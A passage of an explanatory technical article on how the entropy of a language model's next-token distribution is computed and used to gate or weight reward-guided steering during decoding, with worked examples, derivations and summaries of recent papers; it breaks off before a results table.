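# Using the entropy of a next-token distribution to decide how far to trust or steer a language model during generation

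## How a language model picks its next token and how that choice can be steered

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a separate procedure, called the decoding method, picks one. The entropy of this next-token distribution measures how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Computing it takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the probabilities. Some decoding methods use entropy to decide when to rely on the model alone, when to bring in a second model or a scoring model, and how much weight to give each.

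### From text to a chosen token

The network turns each token of the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors layer by layer. The final vector at the last position is the hidden state, h. One more matrix multiplication turns h into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the logits as Wh + b, where W and b are fixed in training.

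Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function makes probabilities of them: it exponentiates each logit, so that every value is positive, and divides by the total, so that the values sum to 1. Most decoding software first divides the logits by a temperature, T:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over all tokens u. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely token, and higher ones spread it more evenly. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities the same.

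After the model computes the distribution, a decoding method selects the next token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability, a rule that *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) writes as an argmax over the vocabulary. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Top-k sampling is a compromise between the two that keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from those. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, so each choice affects every later distribution.

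In an invented example, the text so far is "The soup was" and only three tokens can come next. The table gives their probabilities at three temperatures and, in its last columns, after a kind of steering explained below.

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Guide's score | Steered, β = 1 | Steered, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
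| salty | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| warm | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Greedy decoding picks "awful" at any temperature, since temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability. Sampling at T = 2 picks it about half the time.

### Adding a reward to the score

Developers usually fit a model to human preferences by training it further, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is expensive, and they have to repeat it whenever the preferences change. Steering leaves the base model's weights unchanged and instead changes the next-token distribution, or the chosen token, during generation. The signal comes from a guide, which can be a second language model or, very often, a reward model. A reward model is a network that rates a text with a single number, after training on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to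 the other.

An early and very plain version is ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, proposed. At each step it takes the k most probable tokens, appends each in turn to the text and runs the reward model on the result. Every candidate then gets a score:

score(v) = LM(v) + w · r(text + v)

LM(v) is the base model's output for the token, r is the reward and w is a weight that the user sets. The greedy variant picks the token with the highest score. The stochastic variant applies a softmax to the scores and samples from the resulting distribution. When w is zero, the greedy variant is ordinary greedy decoding.

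Khanov and colleagues tested the rule on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and a public dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Average reward rose 19.56% over greedy decoding, but some gain was to be expected because the same reward model both steered the output and graded it. GPT-4, used as an outside judge on 300 prompts, rated ARGS as good as or better than greedy decoding 64.33% of the time. The figure was 54.33% against top-k sampling, so ARGS lost nearly half of those comparisons.

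The term LM(v) can stand for a token's probability or the logarithm of that probability. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability, while *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm. In the soup example with w = 0.5, the probability version picks "salty" (0.24 + 0.5 is greater than 0.67), but the logarithmic version still picks "awful" (−1.41 + 0.5 is less than −0.41). A weight tuned for one version therefore has to be retuned for the other.

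### The exponential tilt

With logarithms, sampling from the scores at a temperature of 1 gives the rule on which much other work on steering rests, the exponential tilt:

p′(v) ∝ p(v) exp(β r(v))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication one divides the products by their total to make the new probabilities sum to 1. The guidance strength β plays the same role as w. In logits, the tilt is an addition, z(v) + β r(v). In the last two columns of the table, "awful" falls from 0.67 to 0.42 at β = 1, level with "salty", and to 0.09 at β = 3. "Warm" never overtakes "salty", because the guide scores them equally, which leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the base model.

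The tilt is more than a convenient formula. It is the exact answer to an optimisation problem, whose other ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution q has moved from the base distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

It is zero when the two are identical and grows quickly when q favours tokens that p makes improbable. Now look for the q that earns the most reward on average after paying a penalty for moving:

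maximise Σ q(v) r(v) − (1/β) KL(q‖p), with the q(v) summing to 1

Attaching a Lagrange multiplier μ to the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each q(v) to zero gives r(v) − (1/β)(log(q(v)/p(v)) + 1) − μ = 0, which rearranges to log q(v) = log p(v) + β r(v) + a constant. Exponentiating both sides gives the tilt, and the constant becomes the divisor that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The solution is unique because average reward is linear in q and the KL divergence is strictly convex. A large β makes the KL penalty small, so the tilt follows the guide, and at β = 0 q equals p.

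Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove this result for single tokens in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. They include the penalty because they expect a model that differs too much from its base model to get worse at everything the reward leaves out. β can also be positive or negative. *Length Value Model* (2026) derives the same tilt over a limited set of candidates, where r(v) is a prediction related to how much text remains, and uses a negative β to get shorter answers.

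Reward models learn to judge finished responses, so it is difficult to use them to score a half-written sentence. In principle the tilt could apply to whole responses, but Einbinder and colleagues point out that the divisor would then be a sum over every possible complete text. Mudgal and colleagues therefore replace the reward with a value, which is the average reward the text would get if the base model finished it from that point. They train a separate network, a value model, to predict this value.

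### What it costs to steer every token

ARGS and the plain tilt intervene at every token with the same strength. The first drawback is the added computation, because a conventional reward model needs one call for each candidate, or k calls for each token written. Khanov and colleagues reported a slowdown of only 1.9 times with k = 10, but their base model had 2.7 billion parameters and their reward models at most 350 million. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the overhead at about ten times an ordinary pass when k is 10 and the value model is as large as the base model. Rashid and colleagues avoided some of this computation by building a reward model that scores the entire vocabulary in one call, which cut the average generation time on a summarisation task from 19.4 seconds to 2.99.

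No such fix exists for the damage to the text. Khanov and colleagues found that coherence with the prompt fell once w grew too large. Even the reward they were steering towards rose only up to a point and then declined. Hu and colleagues used ARGS to steer every token of a small Qwen3 model and graded the answers with a separate reward model. The score improved from −6.47 to −3.51 on prompts asking for harmful content, but dropped from 1.81 to −9.57 on everyday instructions. These are averages over just 100 prompts each, and the guide clearly matters, since the value model that Hu and colleagues trained raised both scores when it steered every token. But increasing β made the everyday answers worse with that value model too.

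Part of the harm comes from steering when nothing was wrong. Einbinder and colleagues found that ARGS and two tilt-based methods made already safe responses less helpful and less like what the base model would have written. Small changes also accumulate, because the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, as Entesari and colleagues show. In the soup example, the tilt with β = 1 moves the distribution by about 0.12 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A hundred such steps add up to 12 nats. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats because models beyond that point showed marked signs of overfitting to the reward.

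The exponential also magnifies the guide's errors. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the guide's scores are off by at most η, the steered distribution can differ from a perfect guide's by up to tanh(βη/2), measured as the largest gap in probability on any set of tokens. For an error of 0.1, that is 0.05 at β = 1 and 0.46 at β = 10, the highest strength in their experiments. Such errors are common mid-sentence. Rashid and colleagues argue that a reward model trained only on full responses can give unfinished ones arbitrary scores. They also object to value models. If the base model would finish one opening half the time with a response that scores 6 and half the time with one that scores −6, the opening's value is 0. It then ranks below an opening that always leads to a score of 4, although only the first can lead to the best response. This objection matters only if the later steering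 is good enough to reach the response that scores 6.

The effect of an error in the guide's scores depends on the step. Hu and colleagues consider steps where the guide provides no useful information, and calculate that random noise with variance σ² in its scores adds about β²σ²/2 of KL divergence, so doubling the strength β quadruples the divergence. A result of Entesari and colleagues refines this by showing that, for small pushes, the divergence is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. Modest noise does almost nothing when one token already has 99% of the probability, because that variance is tiny, but the same noise can reorder the tokens when several share the probability. A bad guide therefore does the most harm at the same steps where a good guide can change the most.

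### Two questions and two entropies

A fixed β ignores all these differences between steps, but entropy might be used to account for them. Decoding methods use entropy to decide how far to trust a distribution, meaning whether its most probable token is likely to be a good one. They also use it to decide how hard to steer the distribution, meaning whether to apply the tilt at a given step and with what β. These two uses are easy to confuse because the entropy in a formula may be the base model's or the guide's.

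Hu and colleagues steer the base model only when its entropy is above a threshold, reasoning that high entropy marks a point where several continuations are plausible and some may go wrong. They found that this works better than steering at every token. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, instead use the guide's entropy and trust the guide more when it is low. Their guide is a network of 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects tokens proposed by a base model of 3 to 8 billion parameters. With two options, the guide's entropy cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. They found it close to that maximum for most tokens, which means many of the guide's decisions are little better than chance. They define the guide's confidence as the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, then multiply it by a measure of how informative the token is. The guide intervenes only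 when the result is unusually high compared with recent steps.

Steering is better justified when the base model's entropy is high and when the guide's entropy is low, and a method could require both. These conditions don't settle what to do when both distributions are sharply peaked on different tokens. The guide's entropy is also not always available. A reward model that returns one number per text doesn't provide a next-token distribution, so one has to be built from its scores.

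If a formula such as 1/H sets the steering strength β, so that steering gets stronger as the entropy H falls, its effect therefore depends on which model's entropy is used. Steering is strongest where the guide's next-token distribution is most concentrated if H comes from the guide, but where the base model's distribution is most concentrated if H comes from the base model.

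## Computing entropy over a top-k candidate set

The entropy calculation is the same for base models and guides. It takes a list of candidate tokens with a score for each and returns one number. A language model's scores are logits, and a developer can treat a reward model's ratings of the candidates as logits too.

### The calculation

1. Take the logits for the next token and keep the k largest.
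2. Divide each of them by the temperature T.
3. Apply the softmax function to the k results, which gives probabilities q(v) that sum to 1 over the candidates.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ q(v) log q(v).
5. If a value between 0 and 1 is more convenient, divide H by log k.

The order of steps 1 and 2 doesn't matter. A token's surprisal, −log q(v), grows as the token becomes less probable, and entropy is the average surprisal over the candidates. A candidate with zero probability contributes nothing, but code has to treat it separately because the logarithm of zero isn't finite.

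The examples from here on use two invented distributions with k = 4. The decisive one has logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0, and the open one has logits of 3, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2. The table shows the calculation for both at T = 1.

| Candidate | Decisive: logit | q | −q log q | Open: logit | q | −q log q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.973 | 0.026 | 3 | 0.348 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.072 | 2.8 | 0.285 | 0.358 |
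| 3 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 2.5 | 0.211 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 2.2 | 0.156 | 0.290 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.146 | | 1 | 1.343 |

In the decisive example, the top token contributes only 0.026 of the 0.146 nats. The other three tokens have a combined probability of 2.7% but contribute more than 80% of the entropy. When one token has nearly all the probability, the entropy therefore depends mostly on the small probabilities, which truncation and sampling filters remove.

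Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, rewrite the sum in a form that is easier to check by hand. Let Δ(v) be the distance by which a token's logit trails the highest logit, and let Z be the sum of exp(−Δ(v)/T) over the candidates. Then

H = log Z + Σ q(v) Δ(v)/T

For the decisive example, log Z is 0.027 and the sum is 0.119, which again gives 0.146.

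Entropy in nats is easier to interpret as exp(H). If n tokens are equally likely, H is log n and exp(H) is n, so for any other distribution we can read exp(H) as an effective number of candidates. It is 1.16 for the decisive example and 3.83 for the open one.

Dividing by log k works because log k is the highest value that H can reach. The KL divergence of q from the uniform distribution, which gives every candidate a probability of 1/k, is

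KL(q‖uniform) = Σ q(v) log(k q(v)) = log k − H

A KL divergence is never negative, so H cannot exceed log k, and it equals log k only when q is uniform. With k = 4 the maximum is 1.386 nats. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalised entropy of 0.105 for the decisive example and 0.969 for the open one.

Normalised entropy values mean little without k. Dividing by the logarithm of a full 150,000-token vocabulary (11.9) instead of log 4 lowers the open example's normalised entropy from 0.969 to 0.113, almost as low as the decisive example's value with k = 4. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) truncate the distribution because, they argue, the tail of the vocabulary has negligible probability but inflates the denominator of any normalised entropy.

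The decisive example is the more typical of the two. Liao and colleagues put the usual entropy of a next-token distribution at around 0.1 nats. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and grouped its tokens by their role in the answer. With k = 32, the average normalised entropy of these groups ranged from about 0.05 to 0.24, or 0.18 to 0.84 nats.

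### How temperature changes the result

Entropy rises with temperature for every distribution except the uniform one, whose entropy is already at its maximum. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, give a short proof. Differentiating the entropy formula with respect to T produces

dH/dT = −Σ q′(v) log q(v) − Σ q′(v)

where q′(v) is the rate at which a token's probability changes. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0 and the last term vanishes. In the remaining term, log q(v) is z(v)/T minus a constant that is the same for every token, and that constant drops out for the same reason. What is left is −(1/T) Σ z(v) q′(v). The derivative of the softmax function is

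q′(v) = q(v) (E[z] − z(v)) / T²

with E[z] as the average logit under q. Substituting it gives

dH/dT = (E[z²] − E[z]²) / T³ = Var(z) / T³

The variance weights each candidate's logit by its probability. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the logits are equal.

| T | Decisive: H | Normalised | exp(H) | Open: H | Normalised | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 1.235 | 0.891 | 3.44 |
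| 1 | 0.146 | 0.105 | 1.16 | 1.343 | 0.969 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.527 | 2.08 | 1.375 | 0.992 | 3.96 |

Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 multiplies the decisive example's entropy by five but barely changes the open example's. At T = 1, the variance of the logits is 0.52 in the decisive example and 0.08 in the open one, so entropy initially rises much faster in the decisive example.

A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore wrong at another. Suppose an entropy gate allows steering only when entropy exceeds 0.5 nats. At T = 1 it blocks steering in the decisive example, but above about T = 1.58 it allows it, although the logits are the same. No single factor can convert the threshold, because entropy changes with temperature at a different rate for each distribution. The simplest solution is to measure entropy at T = 1, whatever the sampling temperature.

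This problem is worse with reward models, because rewards often lack the natural scale that a language model's logits have. For logits, T = 1 gives the distribution learned in training. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the entropy as dividing T by 10, so a reward model can look confident merely because its rewards span a wide range. Anyone who builds a distribution from rewards has to choose T deliberately and keep it fixed.

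Wang and colleagues used the relation between temperature and entropy to try to keep a mathematics model from becoming overconfident during fine-tuning on worked solutions. They trained the model partly towards a higher-entropy copy of itself. For each token, they set a target up to 0.5 nats above the current entropy, with larger increases where entropy was already high. They then found the temperature that reached this target by binary search, which works because entropy always rises with temperature.

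They also prove that, among all distributions whose entropy exceeds that of p by at least a given amount, the one with the smallest KL divergence from p is p at a higher temperature. The proof resembles the one for the exponential tilt. Minimising the divergence with a multiplier λ on the entropy requirement gives (1 + λ) log q(v) = log p(v) + a constant, so q is proportional to p raised to the power 1/(1 + λ), which is p at a temperature of 1 + λ.

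### What truncation leaves out

Renormalising the top k tokens discards the information about how much probability they held. Let p be the distribution over the whole vocabulary and m the total probability of the top k. Inside the candidate set p(v) = m q(v), so those tokens contribute

−Σ m q(v) log(m q(v)) = −m log m + m H_k

to the full entropy, where H_k is the renormalised top-k entropy. The tail contributes −(1−m) log(1−m) + (1−m) H_tail by the same steps, where H_tail is the entropy of the tail after renormalising it. Adding the two gives

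H = h(m) + m H_k + (1−m) H_tail

with h(m) = −m log m − (1−m) log(1−m). The identity splits the choice of a token into two stages. The term h(m) is the uncertainty about whether the token comes from the candidate set or the tail, and the other terms are the uncertainty within each group, weighted by how often that group supplies the token.

The error always has the same sign. No tail token is more probable than the least probable candidate, so the surprisal −log p(v) of every tail token is at least as large as the candidates' average, which is H_k + log(1/m). The average over the whole vocabulary must then be at least that large too:

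H ≥ H_k + log(1/m)

Top-k entropy can therefore understate the full entropy but never overstate it.

Top-k entropy can be much lower than the full entropy. Suppose a model is about to name a character in a story. It gives one name 48.7% of the probability and three others 1.3% in total. Another 1,000 names share the remaining half equally, at 0.05% each. With k = 4, renormalising gives the same distribution as the decisive example, in which the leading token has 97% and the entropy is 0.146 nats. The full entropy is 0.693 + 0.073 + 3.454 = 4.22 nats, which corresponds to 68 effective candidates. A gate that steers when the top-4 entropy exceeds 1 nat would do nothing here, but it would steer in the open example, where the entropy is 1.343 nats.

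Top-k entropy also has a maximum set by k. When k is 4, the normalised entropy is 1 whether the model spreads its probability equally over four tokens or over 4,000.

If the decoder samples only from the same four candidates, the top-k entropy of 0.146 nats correctly measures how random the next draw will be. It does not measure the model's uncertainty over the full vocabulary, so a gate meant to detect that uncertainty should not rely on it.

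If the k log-probabilities come from the full distribution, they are enough to detect the problem. Exponentiating and adding them gives m. Each tail token has at most the probability of the last candidate, p_k, which gives a lower bound:

H ≥ −Σ p(v) log p(v) + (1−m) log(1/p_k)

where the sum runs over the top k only. For the character's name, the bound is 3.78 nats, fairly close to the true 4.22 and very far from 0.146. An upper bound comes from spreading the tail's probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens it is 6.73 nats, so the lower bound is much more useful here.

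Temperature makes truncation riskier because it moves probability into the tail. Liao and colleagues analyse a simplified distribution in which one token leads and the other N − 1 all trail it by the same distance Δ. When entropy is low, it is approximately

H ≈ (N−1) (Δ/T) exp(−Δ/T)

With N = 150,000 and Δ = 16, the tail holds 1.7% of the probability at T = 1, and the exact full entropy is 0.28 nats. At T = 1.5 the tail holds 78% and the full entropy is 9.8 nats, while the top-4 entropy is still below 0.001. The open example reaches only 1.37 nats at that temperature, so raising T reverses which of the two distributions looks more uncertain. Real logits don't all trail the top one by the same distance, but individually negligible tokens can add up in the same way.

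From this model Liao and colleagues derive a rule for multiplying the entropy by a factor α, which they use to keep entropy steady during reinforcement learning:

T_new ≈ T (1 + T log α / (log N + log log N))

For a vocabulary of 150,000, raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.05 is enough to double the entropy. The same increase raises the top-4 entropy of the decisive example by 18%. The rule is meant for small corrections to distributions that are already concentrated. It would be badly wrong for the open example, whose entropy cannot double at any temperature.

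Researchers choose very different values of k. Wang and colleagues use 512, mainly for speed, because a binary search computes each token's entropy many times. Training took about 4% longer than with a fixed temperature. They justify the truncation by arguing that softmax distributions are typically heavy-tailed, so the most probable tokens dominate the entropy. But truncation loses the most when the tail is heavy, so the better argument for 512 is that it leaves out less of the tail than 4 or 32 would.

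Liu, Chen and colleagues use 32 candidates, the smallest number they compared (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) that held at least 99.5% of the probability in every group of tokens. The entropy over these candidates can still fall noticeably short of the full entropy. With m = 0.995, h(m) is 0.031 nats, and a tail spread evenly over 150,000 tokens would add another 0.060. The total of 0.09 nats is almost as much as the typical entropy that Liao and colleagues report, although real tails are less even, so they add less.

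Their comparison also shows how much k affects the normalised value. Compared with k = 32, the average for a group of tokens differed by up to 0.202 at k = 2, 0.077 at k = 8, 0.034 at k = 16 and 0.026 at k = 64. Some difference is inevitable because the divisor log k also changes. The trained model's accuracy hardly depended on k. It ranged from 42.3% to 43.1% for k between 8 and 64, while repeated runs at k = 32 had a standard deviation of 0.56 points. However, their method uses entropy only to help distribute a correction that changes each token's training signal by at most 10%. A gate that depends on entropy alone could be more sensitive to k, and so could inverse-entropy voting, which was tested with k from 5 to 20, as a later section describes.

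### Units, filters and commercial interfaces

Entropy is in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat is 1.443 bits, so the decisive example has an entropy of 0.146 nats, or 0.210 bits. With a threshold of 0.2, it would count as certain in nats but uncertain in bits. Normalised entropy avoids this problem because the unit cancels. The effective number of candidates is also the same in either unit, provided it is computed as e^H for nats and 2^H for bits.

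A more common source of confusion is whether the probabilities come from before or after the sampling filters. Entropy computed after the filters measures the randomness left in the draw rather than the uncertainty in the model's own distribution. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, it keeps all four tokens of the open example, and the entropy stays at 1.343. In the decisive example, it keeps only the leading token, which has 97% of the probability, so the entropy drops from 0.146 to zero and a weight of 1/H becomes infinite.

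vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models with downloadable weights, returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, according to an answer on its forum titled *How to get probs directly*. It also has a "processed" setting, which vLLM's developers changed to return values after applying temperature, top-k and top-p. The user sets the maximum number of log-probabilities with the option max_logprobs, according to another forum answer, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* Tokens outside the requested number don't appear in the output.

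Raw log-probabilities can replace logits in step 1 of the calculation because they differ from the logits only by a constant. A developer can divide them by any T and apply softmax again. The total m is harder to recover at a new temperature because it depends on the whole vocabulary.

Users of commercial models have fewer choices. In 2026, the interfaces of the three leading American developers return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens or for none, depending on the model and the route:

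- **OpenAI:** The documentation of its Java library, in *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, describes log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. But in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its main interfaces, the company warns that support for parameters can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained 20 from GPT-5.4 but still ran into the fault with GPT-5.4-mini, in a request that set reasoning effort to "none".
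- **Google:** The parameter accepts a number from 1 to 20, according to the reference pages of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. The values are natural logarithms, as the tutorial Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the entropy comes out in nats. Newer models have dropped the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why those two models returned nothing, and the reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer provide log-probabilities and that this is intended.
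- **Anthropic:** Programs written for OpenAI's interface can call Claude through a compatibility layer, but it ignores both log-probability settings, as Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* shows. Most unsupported settings produce no error message, so a program can request the values and simply not receive them.

With 20 log-probabilities, a developer can compute the top-20 entropy, divide it by log 20 (about 3.0) and use the lower bound above to check for a heavy tail. This is enough to measure entropy after generation. Steering is harder because a gate has to act before the model adds the next token, and an interface that returns log-probabilities with the finished text doesn't allow that. Most methods in this field therefore need a model whose logits the developer can read and change during generation.

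### Other measures of uncertainty

The KL divergence from uniform is log k minus H, so at a fixed k it gives the same information as entropy but falls as entropy rises. It is 1.241 nats for the decisive example and 0.043 for the open one. Dividing it by log k gives 1 minus the normalised entropy, which Liu, Chen and colleagues use to measure confidence. The identity also explains a problem Wang and colleagues describe, which arises when a model is trained to have higher entropy everywhere. Such training pulls every distribution towards uniform, including those for names and numbers, where low entropy was justified.

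The probability of the top token takes less computation than entropy, and some steering methods use it instead to decide when to act. It is 0.973 in the decisive example and 0.348 in the open one. However, it doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. At T = 2, the top token in the decisive example has a probability of 0.789. With four candidates, the entropy could then be anywhere from 0.52 nats, if one other token has all the remaining probability, to 0.75 nats, if the other three share it equally. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it could be as high as 3.0 nats.

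The gap between the two highest probabilities shows whether the leading token has a close rival. It can rank distributions by certainty in the opposite order from entropy. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the gap is 0 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one token has 0.5 and three others have a sixth each, the gap rises to 0.33, which suggests more certainty, but the entropy rises to 1.24 nats, which suggests less. The gap is the better measure if the concern is that a small adjustment will change the top token, while entropy is better if the number of plausible continuations matters.

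*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap to avoid computing entropy over the full vocabulary. Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. The method compares the final prediction with the one from the first pass and pushes the logits further in the direction they moved. The strength of the push is a maximum value multiplied by 1 minus the gap, which would be 4% of the maximum for the decisive example and 94% for the open one.

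On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a model with 2.6 billion parameters solved 61.9% of problems without the method, 70.6% with a fixed strength and 73.3% with the variable one. But on AIME 2025, the fixed strength scored higher, at 58.3% against 56.9%. Averaged over three benchmarks, varying the strength added 0.6 points for this model, while the push itself added almost 7. These results only weakly support adjusting the strength to uncertainty, and they don't show whether the gap is a better signal than entropy.

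Entropy, the top probability and the gap depend only on the distribution, not on which token the decoder drew. Liu, Chen and colleagues add a margin for the drawn token, which is its log-probability minus the logarithm of the average probability of its three strongest competitors. The margin is negative when the drawn token is less likely than those competitors are on average. They compared entropy and the margin late in training, on answers that were wrong even though the search had found the evidence. About 16% of tokens had a normalised entropy above 0.5 and about 20% had a negative margin, but only about 5% had both. A method that used only one of these measures would therefore miss many of the tokens identified by the other.

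All these measures use a single step, which makes them noisy. In *ARES*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) compute entropy over the full vocabulary with a temperature-scaled softmax and find that it is often high at punctuation marks and function words, where little depends on the choice. Averaging over a window of consecutive tokens identified the important points in a model's reasoning more accurately than single-token entropy. Windows of four to eight tokens worked best, and windows of 16 to 32 diluted the signal. Their window starts at the current token and extends forwards, so the average can't be computed until the model has generated the next few tokens. This works for them because they go back and try alternative continuations during training. A gate that has to decide immediately could average over the preceding tokens instead, but it would then react late to a sudden rise in entropy.

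## What high entropy says about a step in the text

The argument for steering at high-entropy steps is that it should do little harm to fluency. When the base model gives several tokens substantial probability, a guide can choose among them, and the model might well have generated the chosen token anyway. When one token has nearly all the probability, steering can change the text only by forcing in an improbable token. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "decision points" for steps whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

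Steering changes the distribution much more in the decisive example than in the open one. Suppose the guide gives the second candidate a score of 1 and the others 0, and we increase β until that candidate has a probability of 0.5. In the open example, this takes β = 0.92 and produces a KL divergence of 0.10 nats. In the decisive example, it takes β = 4.01 and produces 1.33 nats, 13 times as much.

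A general formula holds for small pushes. Let V be the variance of the guide's scores, with each candidate weighted by its probability under the base model. Differentiating the tilted distribution with respect to β shows that the average score rises by about βV. The KL divergence is about β²V/2, by the result of Entesari and colleagues. Setting βV equal to a desired gain g and eliminating β gives

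KL ≈ g² / (2V)

The same gain therefore requires a smaller change to the model's distribution where V is larger. Low entropy keeps V small whatever the guide's scores are. If the scores span a range R and the top token has probability p₁, V cannot exceed (1 − p₁)R², which is 0.027R² for the decisive example. High entropy allows a large V but doesn't guarantee one. If the guide gives every candidate the same score, V is zero and steering changes nothing, even at maximum entropy.

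The argument also assumes that improbable tokens are worse, which is false when the model is confidently wrong. It is useful only if the candidates at high-entropy steps lead to texts that differ in some way that matters. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from models solving mathematics problems.

### Where the high-entropy tokens are

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, write out its reasoning on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and computed the full-vocabulary entropy at each of more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 nats at only 20%. An entropy of 0.672 nats corresponds to 1.96 effective candidates, so the model had fewer than two at four steps out of five.

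Entropy is distributed just as unevenly in other datasets. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines two large collections of worked mathematics solutions. The 0.5% of tokens with the highest entropy have at least about 1.55 nats in one collection and 1.60 in the other, equivalent to a choice among nearly five equally likely tokens.

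Among tokens that appeared more than 100 times, Wang, Yu and colleagues listed the 100 with the highest average entropy and the 100 with the lowest. The high-entropy list contains connecting words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption or a definition, such as "suppose" and "define". The low-entropy list consists mostly of word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports the same two groups. This is roughly what one would expect, since spelling and syntax leave few ways to finish a word or close a bracket, while a new sentence can begin with a consequence, an objection or a new assumption.

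A fixed list of high-entropy words can't replace the entropy calculation, because a word's entropy depends on its context. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that many high-entropy tokens have "twins", tokens with the same word stem but very low entropy. For example, "because" may be one of many options at the start of a clause but almost certain after "this is".

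High-entropy tokens also tend to occur close together. In answers to mathematics, coding and science questions, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Sample Where You Struggle*) found small clusters of high-entropy positions separated by long stretches where the next token was nearly certain. Their method works on blocks of 192 tokens, and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 56.7% of blocks had low entropy throughout. An entropy gate would stay shut through such stretches and then open several times in quick succession, so a guide's computation would come in bursts.

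Guo and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters. They do not establish whether the pattern holds in models ten times that size, or after heavier instruction tuning, which sharpens the distributions and leaves fewer high-entropy steps.

### What happens when only those tokens change

If high-entropy tokens determine where the reasoning goes, changing them should affect the answer more than changing other tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues tested this by using one temperature for steps with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. They varied one temperature while holding the other at 1 and measured the average score on the two AIME competitions.

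Lowering the temperature hurt far more at the high-entropy steps than elsewhere. This follows partly from the mathematics, because a lower temperature hardly changes a distribution that already has almost all its probability on one token. Raising the temperature is more informative. A moderate increase at the high-entropy steps improved the score, while an increase at the other steps did much worse and could make the model write nonsense. In the decisive example, going from T = 1 to T = 2 raises the chance of drawing a token other than the leading one from 2.7% to 21%. A model that takes this risk at four steps out of five will soon write a wrong digit or a broken word. This supports the low-entropy half of the argument, that departing from a concentrated distribution is harmful.

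In the other experiment, Wang, Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train on mathematics problems, with an automatic check rewarding correct answers. Normally every token in an answer contributes to the update, but they used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

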